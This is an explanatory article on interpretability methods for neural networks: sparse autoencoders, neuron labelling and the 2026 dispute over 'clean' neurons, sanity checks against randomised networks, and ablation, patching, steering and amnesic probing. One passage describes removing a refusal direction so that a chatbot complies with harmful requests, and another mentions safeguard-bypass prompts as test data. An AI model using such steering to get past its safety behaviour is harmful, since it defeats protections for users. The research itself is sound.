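A probe can find only concepts that somebody has labeled. Sparse autoencoders became popular because they need no labels, and because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. If this is true, a method that finds these combinations should produce units that are less polysemantic than neurons.

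In a standard version, the autoencoder takes a layer's activations a and computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, then uses f to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁) and â = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction of length 1, and the corresponding entry of f determines how much of that direction to add. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

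‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. A layer of 512 neurons might have several thousand features, with only a few dozen above zero at once.

Neither term includes the network's output. The autoencoder learns directions that describe the recorded activations compactly, and later layers may or may not depend on those directions. In the toy network, when both neurons are 1, a separate feature for each gives a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for the diagonal direction reconstructs the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If the autoencoder has enough features, training therefore favors learning one for "both inputs are on", a combination that occurs in 45% of the training data but plays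 no part in how the network computes its output.

Researchers often test an autoencoder by replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network performs. This is an intervention, and a small loss of performance means that the features together preserve most of what the network's performance depends on. It doesn't establish what any one feature does. Some later autoencoders are also trained to limit the reconstruction's effect on the network's output, which answers part of this objection. But the usual method still summarises observations, and Joshi and colleagues class the resulting features as associational evidence for a compact description, which need not be unique. Two training runs on the same network can produce partly different sets of features.

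A 2024 study, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, shows why people still find autoencoders useful. It applied them to an image-recognition network that Olah and his colleagues had used in their early work on circuits. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into features that each responded to a narrower range of images. But *Methodological disaster zone* recounts complaints that training autoencoders depends more on judgement than on systematic method, and that autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering their behaviour.

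### Naming a feature and scoring the name

An autoencoder's features come without labels. To label one, researchers run a large amount of text through the network, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They can label ordinary neurons the same way.

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (OpenAI, 2023) automated both the writing and the scoring of explanations. One language model wrote an explanation of a neuron from sample passages. A second model, given only the explanation and some text, guessed how active the neuron would be at each token (a word or piece of a word). The score was essentially the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A quicker method is to show a model some passages and ask which should activate the feature.

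Both methods test whether the label predicts when a feature is active. A label can do this perfectly for a feature that has no effect, as "x2 is on" does for h2. A label can also score well when it is wrong about what activates the feature. In the training data, 90% of the requests that activate h2 are abusive, so someone who read a sample of them might well label the neuron "abusive request". That label would be right for 90% of these requests until the data changed.

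Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this kind of error in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and described it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took sentences from several sources, including Wikipedia articles, books and Quora questions, and found the ones in each source that activated individual neurons most strongly. A neuron's top sentences within one source often shared an obvious theme, so a reader would have labelled the neuron with some confidence. But its top sentences in another source often had a different theme, or none. The same was true of directions that combined many neurons.

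"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" found that a neuron can appear to have different meanings in different datasets. The paper attributed this partly to the narrowness of the datasets, each of which covers a small part of the English that people could write. Another cause is that BERT tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar activations, so the few sentences that lie farthest in any direction are often near one another and hence alike. A reader sees a common theme in them even if the direction as a whole has no simple meaning. The paper recommends checking every label on several datasets. This removes many false labels, but the labels that remain still describe only what activates the neuron, not how it affects the model's output.

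### The dispute over "clean" neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition with Olah. His working hypothesis is that apparently polysemantic neurons mostly respond to related things, and that poor tools and flawed network designs made them look like arbitrary mixtures. In the usual pattern, which he calls "recursive generalization", a neuron begins with one concept and branches out to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

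The essay's most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), Cammarata's team generated images that raised the neuron's activation and others that lowered it. V shapes, including fox faces, flames and jets of water, raised it, while round shapes lowered it. Because these experiments changed the input, they support a causal claim about what triggers the neuron, but they don't show how the neuron affects the network's output.

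The essay's other claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Did anyone intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood | Texts that activate them | No |
| Neurons branch out from one concept to related ones | Their responses at different stages of training | No |
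| Autoencoder features respond to a broader range of inputs than neurons do | Comparison of responses | No |
| The "dog" neurons that carry a car signal in InceptionV1 detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides | Tracing and ablation of the circuit | Yes, on activations |
| Ordinary design improvements make 99–100% of last-layer neurons in a vision model easy to interpret | Networks trained with and without the improvements | Yes, on the design, but researchers judged the result from the neurons' responses |
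| With 10 neurons in place of 480, one layer of InceptionV1 merges related shapes instead of mixing unrelated ones | Retraining with the smaller layer | Yes, on the design, with the result judged in the same way |

The retraining experiment bears directly on superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated concepts with the same ones. In one case, ten neurons had detected curves at different angles, and after retraining a single neuron did so. This is good evidence about that layer, but it doesn't establish what happens in a language model. The claim that autoencoder features are broader than neurons is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results on InceptionV1. Both the claim and those results are based on how narrowly a unit responds, which can't show whether the network uses neurons or features as its units.

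The 90% figure attracted the most attention and is the most vulnerable to labelling problems. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with the cutoff for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and advises against relying on it too heavily. The auditing tool also used only the text before each token, so it assigned the "Titanic" neuron some unrelated functions when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". In 2023, OpenAI's project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The increase from 1.7% to 90% reflects newer networks, better tools and a different criterion, so it doesn't measure how much clearer the neurons themselves have become.

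Other researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds his complaint that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. Hilton's claim is compatible with the 90% figure, because someone could label nearly every neuron in a model and still be unable to explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

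The choice of texts raises the same problem here as it did with BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Interpretability matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly, so labels that hold only on ordinary text would fail when people most need them.

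Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies more on intervention. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups on every run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So most of the neurons' combined effect comes from strong activations, which labels also describe best. This answers one worry about labels written from a neuron's strongest examples, which is that the weaker activations they describe less well might matter more.

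*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical study, repeated the ablations on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own model, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% if it includes a group of always-active neurons that Goodfire had left alone. These results weaken the claim of sparsity, since nobody can follow an explanation with 286,000 parts. They don't test the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

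Tigges and colleagues also scored written descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is easier than it sounds because random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject. If a neuron is strongly active in 1 passage in 1,000 and the judge is right about 95% of passages of either kind, then out of 100,000 passages it would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick about 5,000.

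In a second, more demanding test, researchers replaced a neuron's activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the original values. The result shows that the description captures the parts of the neuron's activity that matter to the network. But we can't tell from this what the neuron contributes, because the network's weights turn the restored activation into the same effect as before, whether or not anyone knows what that effect is.

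What activates a neuron can differ from what it contributes to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts: questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John", and its triggers alone make it look like a mixture of hacking and scripture. When Shone and Dunlap classified neurons by what they contribute, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

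That result supports much of Cammarata's optimism, but only for neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects neurons to be free of superposition while the residual stream still depends on something like it. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Many probes and autoencoders read it too, so the absence of superposition in neurons would not make the labels from those tools more reliable.

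## Testing findings against randomised networks

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study, which was a warning about careless statistics.

A brain scan consists of many thousands of small blocks, and researchers test each one separately for a response. If they accept any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, 1,000 tests on pure noise will give about 50 false positives. To avoid this, they need a stricter threshold when they run more tests, which is called correcting for multiple comparisons.

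AI's nearest equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing. If an interpretability method gives much the same explanation for both, the explanation probably doesn't describe anything the trained network learned.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. The salmon's brain contained no information about the pictures, so the positive results were flukes. A random network's activations still carry information about its input, so a probe can succeed by using that information, and correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove that success. Researchers therefore have to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with chance.

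### Plausible results from untrained networks

Researchers first noticed the problem in saliency maps, which highlight the pixels important to a network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed that the maps could still look plausible after an image-recognition network's weights were randomised. A map that traces the outline of a dog looks convincing even if the network can't tell a dog from a boat. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomised language models with surprisingly high accuracy.

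Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each Pythia language model, with model sizes ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

| Version | Layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random layers | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Trained |
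| Fully random | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Untrained | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | New random numbers every time a token appears |

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. The model then judged, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the right ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average scores for the trained and randomised networks were much closer to each other than to the control's.

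Among ten individual features from layers 0 to 16 of the largest model, scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 in the trained model, 0.62 to 0.97 in the version with random layers, and 0.46 to 0.57 in the control. Ten features are too few to compare averages, but they show that a random network can produce features with high scores.

Many of these features respond to a single word. One feature at layer 16 of the model with random layers responds to "record" and scores 0.97. A feature at layer 20 of the trained model responds to parts of many different surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and scores 0.90. The surname feature is more abstract, but the score measures only how well the description fits.

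Trained and random networks did differ in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features at later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models but stayed narrow in the random ones. Heap and colleagues criticise the use of average description scores as evidence of learned computation. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing beyond what random networks contain, and they cite earlier studies in which trained and random networks differed.

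The control suggests that the random networks' features come at least partly from the input tokens. In the other versions, a token always starts as the same list of numbers, so random layers can still pass on which token appeared. Suppose the activations are x = Dz, where z is a long list of concept strengths, mostly zero, and each column of D is a concept's direction. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The strengths are the same and only the directions have changed, so an autoencoder may still be able to find the concepts. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make activations sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

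In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random, in another they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and in a third they let each direction move only a limited distance from a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well individual features matched known concepts. On a test of editing the model's behaviour they scored slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72, so a score based on interventions can also fail to distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from a partly randomised one.

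I think this comparison is less damning than it looks, because each version still lets the autoencoder learn a good deal. In the third version, a direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, r. The direction 0.8r + 0.6u meets that limit for any unit vector u perpendicular to r. Its similarity to u is 0.6, whereas two random directions in a layer of 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So training can still turn a "random" direction a long way towards a real concept.

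Another of their experiments is harder to rebut, because they knew the right features in advance. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

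### Comparing a network with many random copies

A single random network is a weak basis for comparison, because random networks also differ from one another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test that uses many of them:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make B copies of the network and randomise them.
3. Apply the same method to every copy, which for a probe means fitting a new one each time, and calculate the scores.
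4. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The added 1s count the trained network as one of the B + 1 networks, where B is the number of copies. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank, and its chance of beating every copy would be at most 1/(B + 1). A researcher who reports a finding only when p is 0.05 or less will therefore get a false positive in at most 5% of such cases, whatever the value of B.

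The paper adds that no dead-salmon results can remain if the copies are fully random. This is too strong, because there is still a 5% risk of false positives.

The conclusion that a low p-value supports depends on what the researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomise the labels, while tests against randomised copies usually randomise the network.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a low p supports |
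|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The network's layout and the inputs | Training improved the score |
| The layers but not the embeddings | What the embeddings learned | Training the layers improved the score |
| The directions of the activations, by rotating them all together | Everything a linear probe can read | The individual neurons are special |
| The labels | The network and its activations | The activations predict the labels |

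Rotating the activations is useless for testing a linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate with them and give the same readings. But it would be a good test of the claim that individual neurons are unusually easy to label. The method of randomising also matters. Heap and colleagues found that, on some measures, models with newly drawn weights resembled the trained models more than models with their initial, pre-training weights did, perhaps because the new weights matched the trained ones in size.

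### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks. The December 2025 version used 20 random copies, and a November 2026 revision used 100.

For the first task, the researchers ran 1,000 IMDb film reviews through BERT. They averaged each layer's activations over the text and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the randomised copies at any layer.

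The averaging probably explains much of this. If every word has its own list of numbers, even a random one, the average depends on which words the review contains. Words like "awful" and "wonderful" are strong clues to what a review is like, and a probe can learn to recognise them from the average even without BERT's training.

The second task was to identify the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. The trained model's accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers did significantly better than the random copies. Their advantage over the random copies was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline that always gives the most common answer. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already easy to read from the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

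For the third task, the researchers probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of named places. In the randomised copies, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the copies' scores. A small gap can equal this many standard deviations if the copies' scores are very similar.

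The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings. To support this, the trained layers would need to score above the embeddings' own R² of 0.45, not just above the random copies' 0.38. Layers that passed the embeddings on unchanged would still score 0.45 without adding any geographic information.

### How many copies are enough

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough for a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing all twelve of BERT's layers brings back the salmon problem. If the tests were independent and training made no difference, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

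The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For twelve layers this gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042.

| Random copies | Smallest possible p | Can a layer pass at 0.05? | Can a layer pass at 0.05/12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 0.0099 | Yes | No |
| 239 | 0.0042 | Yes | Yes |

With 20 or even 100 copies, a layer could outscore every copy by a wide margin and still fail the corrected test. Researchers can avoid needing 239 copies by putting the layers' scores on a common scale, then comparing the trained network's best layer with each copy's best layer. This is one test instead of twelve, so 20 copies are enough to reach 0.05.

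This limit probably doesn't explain the sentiment result. Some layers passed the part-of-speech test with 100 copies, which Bonferroni's correction would have made impossible, so the researchers must have used a more lenient standard. If they used 0.05 without any correction, a layer could fail only if at least five of the 100 copies scored at least as well.

The sentiment test may still have had low power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real difference. The researchers fitted each probe on 900 examples at a time, and each of BERT's layers has 768 activations. A probe with almost as many weights as examples can easily fit accidental patterns, and these errors could hide a modest benefit from training. The trained model's advantage over the copies also grew in the later layers, which suggests that a larger sample might reveal a difference. Although the result is good evidence that beating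 random guessing means little here, it is weak evidence that BERT's training adds nothing to what a probe can detect about sentiment.

### Passing the test without affecting the output

A network can also rely on a signal that fails the test. In the toy network, h1 copies x1 and passes it to the output. Suppose we make copies with random weights between the inputs and the two neurons, so that h1 = ax1 + bx2 and h2 = cx1 + dx2. A linear probe that reads both neurons can still recover x1 exactly, because

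(dh1 − bh2) / (ad − bc) = x1,

unless ad happens to equal bc. Every copy therefore ties with the original network, and p = (B + 1)/(B + 1) = 1. The test finds nothing special about the original, even though its output depends entirely on h1.

The opposite mistake can occur if we score h2 by its correlation with x2, which is exactly 1 in the original network. In the copies, h2 mixes both inputs, so the correlation is lower. With 100 copies, p is therefore 1/101, the lowest possible value. If the original weights came from training, this is good evidence that training made h2 match x2, even though h2 has no effect on the output.

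## Showing that a signal is used by intervening on it

Since recordings can't distinguish the toy network from the correcting network, somebody has to change h2 and see what happens to the output.

Intervention experiments became common in interpretability later than probes did. Mueller and colleagues trace the current work to a few studies from 2017 and 2018, in which researchers forced neurons on or off, or used a probe to decide how to edit a network's activations. The approach spread after 2020, when researchers began scoring individual components of language models for causal importance.

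### Ablation, patching and steering

An experimenter runs the network on an input x, replaces the value of a signal z partway through, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The weights, the input, the earlier activations and the rest of z's layer all stay the same. The experimenter then takes some measure m of the output, such as the probability of a refusal, and compares it with an undisturbed run:

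effect = m(x) − m(x | do(z = z′)).

The main procedures differ in the replacement value, z′.

In ablation, z′ contains no information about the current input. The experimenter sets the signal to zero, do(z = 0), or to its average over many inputs, do(z = z̄). Early neural network researchers often ablated neurons at random. According to Millière and Buckner, this showed that performance tends to decline gradually as the damage grows, as it does in brains. Later researchers ablated specific neurons to learn what those neurons did.

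In activation patching, z′ is the value the signal had on another input x′, so the intervention is do(z = z(x′)). If x is a harmful request and x′ a harmless one, patching shows whether the signal accounts for the difference in the network's replies.

In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the existing activations a. The intervention is do(a = a + αv), where α sets its strength.

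| Procedure on the toy network | Input | Output before | Output after changing h1 | Output after changing h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablation to the average, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Patching from the input 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steering with α = 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All of these procedures show that the output depends on h1 and not on h2. Over the whole training set, setting h1 to zero reduces the share of cases where the output equals x1 from 100% to 50%, while setting h2 to zero leaves it at 100%.

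The result of patching depends on the second input. In the correcting network, the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1. If we patch in h2 from (0, 0), the output changes to 0. If we patch it in from (0, 1), the output stays at 1, because h2 is 1 on both inputs. A null result is therefore little evidence that the network doesn't use the signal, unless the signal differed between the two runs.

People often steer along a direction that a probe has found. The penalised probe described earlier gave h1 a weight of 0.7 and h2 a weight of 0.2. Steering the toy network along that direction raises the output by 0.7α, entirely through h1. So successful steering shows that some part of the direction matters, but not which part.

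### Whether a signal is needed or enough

Removing a signal tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. In the toy network, h1 is both, because the output cannot be 1 without it and turning it on always makes the output 1.

Suppose we add a neuron h4 that also copies x1, and the output is 1 if either h1 or h4 is on. On the input (1, 1), removing h1 changes nothing, because h4 is still on. On the input (0, 0), turning on h1 makes the output 1. So h1 is enough to make the output 1, but not needed. This is a case of overdetermination, one of several reasons interventions can mislead. If the output is 1 only when both neurons are on, removing h1 on (1, 1) changes the output to 0, but turning on h1 alone on (0, 0) leaves it at 0, so h1 is needed but not enough.

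Someone who thinks a direction in a chatbot's activations produces refusals should run two experiments. They can remove the direction on harmful requests and see whether the chatbot complies, and add it on harmless requests and see whether the chatbot refuses.

### Selective units and erased grammar

A unit in an image-recognition network is selective if it responds much more strongly to one class of image than to others. Probes tend to pick out these units as important. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) tested whether the networks rely on them by ablating groups of units in four networks (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). Removing highly selective units did only slight damage, and only in some cases. The units' importance to probes was only weakly related to their importance in ablations.

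Selectivity predicted the damage better when combined with a unit's average activity. One likely reason is that a unit adds its activation times a weight to the input of each neuron it feeds, so removing a selective but barely active unit changes those inputs little. Probes were still somewhat useful, probably because the units they picked out overlapped with those the networks relied on.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a way to ablate a property instead of a unit. They trained a linear probe for the property, took its direction θ, and removed that direction from the activations:

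a′ = a − (θ · a / ‖θ‖²) θ.

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe was at most about one percentage point more accurate than always giving the most common answer. Finally, they measured how well the network could still do its task.

Removing hundreds of directions could damage a network whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT's final activations, which have 768 dimensions. Before any erasure, BERT identified the right word about 94% of the time, which was easy because the word was visible in the input.

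| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
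| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the ends of phrases far more often than chance, but erasing that information did not reduce the model's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information reduced performance greatly, and much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, although six is a small sample.

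The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because erasing them left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The phrase results apply only to the final activations, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its training, erasing phrase ends reduced accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

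Erasing one property can also erase others that correlate with it. To erase x2 from the toy network, we would first remove h2. But h1 still predicts x2 in 90% of cases, so we would then remove h1 too, which would destroy the output. Elazar and colleagues checked for this problem by giving the network the correct label for the erased property and retraining its last step. In the toy network, giving back x2 would restore only 90% accuracy, which would show that the procedure had erased something else as well. In BERT, giving back the labels restored accuracy to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations.

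Neuroscientists have found a similar gap between what they can decode and what the brain seems to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study of human vision by Grootswagers and colleagues. The researchers could decode the category of a viewed object from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how the viewer categorised it. These predictions still rest on correlation, so they narrow down the candidates without showing which signals cause the viewer's choice.

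### Reasoning without words

Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of those steps with sets of activations, called latent thoughts, that the network feeds back into itself. Because nobody can read these thoughts directly, researchers have looked for patterns in them and taken the patterns as evidence of how the models reason.

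*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these claims. One is that a model called Coconut searches a graph by considering several routes at once and gradually settling on the right one. The other is that a model called CODI uses its thoughts as a scratchpad for intermediate results in arithmetic.

The researchers trained versions of both models from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gave each about six latent thoughts. They tested them on 500 graph problems and 1,319 arithmetic word problems. They also trained two controls:

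- The pause model had the same training stages as Coconut but did not feed its activations back. Fixed, learned inputs took the place of the thoughts.
- The shuffled model did feed its activations back, but 30% of its training updates came from stages out of the usual order.

The search pattern was at least as clear in the pause model as in Coconut, although the pause model should lack it if feeding activations back produces the pattern. After one thought, the most likely candidate was on a route to the target in about 65% of graphs for both models. After four thoughts, this rose to 93% for Coconut and 97% for the pause model.

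This doesn't rule out that Coconut is searching, because the pause model might perform a similar search without feedback. Removing the thoughts is a more direct test. Coconut's accuracy on the graph problems was 98.0% with the thoughts and 97.8% without them, so it can solve these problems without any search the thoughts may contain.

For arithmetic, the researchers decoded each thought into words and checked whether it matched an intermediate result in the written solution. They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

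| Model | Thoughts that matched an intermediate result | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model | 62% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 45% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Shuffled model | 42% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 42% | 41.8% | 25–26% |

The pause model had the most readable thoughts but lost only five points without them. CODI and the shuffled model had equally readable thoughts, yet removing them hurt CODI and helped the shuffled model. So readability did not show how much a model depended on its thoughts, or even whether they helped.

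The two measures agreed somewhat better when Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model. The shuffled model had by far the least readable thoughts, with a match rate of 9%, and lost only about two points without them. The other three models had match rates from 30% to 73%, but each lost 21 to 23 points. Very low readability went with low dependence here, but above that level readability made little difference.

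The researchers also patched thoughts between problems. They recorded a clean run, then ran the model on a problem with a different answer and inserted activations from the clean run. To score the result, they used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

recovery = 1 − (divergence of the patched run from the clean run) / (divergence of the unpatched run from the clean run).

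If the divergence falls from 10 to 2, for example, recovery is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean output, and a negative score means it increased the divergence.

On the graph problems, patching the thoughts recovered almost nothing, while patching the prompt recovered a lot. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery in the GPT-2 versions of Coconut, CODI and the shuffled model. A signal can strongly influence a network and still make it worse at its task. The shuffled model's thoughts clearly affected its answers, but it did better without them. It solved 184 problems only when it had no thoughts and 74 only when it had them.

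The last experiment resembles steering. The researchers used gradients to find the few directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, then multiplied the thought's component along those directions by α, where 0 removes the component and values above 1 amplify it. On the graph problems, removing the component had little effect on accuracy. Strong amplification changed many of Coconut's and the pause model's answers, more than amplifying random directions did, so the thoughts could change the answer even though they were not needed.

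Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts influence a model to varying degrees, and that asking whether the model uses or bypasses them is too simple. The removal and patching results support this well. The amplification results are weaker, because α went as high as 100, far beyond anything the models normally encounter. On arithmetic, amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the chosen ones. The models were also small, and each was trained for a single task, so larger general-purpose models may use latent thoughts differently.

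### A case where probes and interventions agree

Probing and intervention sometimes agree. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT preferred "goes" to "go". To choose the correct form reliably, a network needs some information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

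Linear probes decoded the noun's grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer. The researchers then used amnesic probing to erase number, either at the noun or at the position of the hidden verb. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy on the agreement task, in percentage points.

| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Random directions removed at the noun | Number erased at the hidden verb |
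|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

BERT later used the information that the probes found in its early layers. Erasing that information seriously impaired performance, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. From layer 9 onwards, probes could still read grammatical number at the noun, but erasing it there had no effect. By then, the information had reached the verb's position, where erasing it did impair performance.

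The interventions also showed how information about the noun's number reached the verb. BERT moves information between words through a mechanism called attention. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the hidden verb from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40. Much of the information therefore reached the verb through other words. A probe could have detected the noun's number at each of those words, but it could not have shown how the information got from the noun to the verb.

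### When a signal represents something

Researchers often say that a signal "represents" a property, which seems to claim more than that a probe can decode it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
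- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

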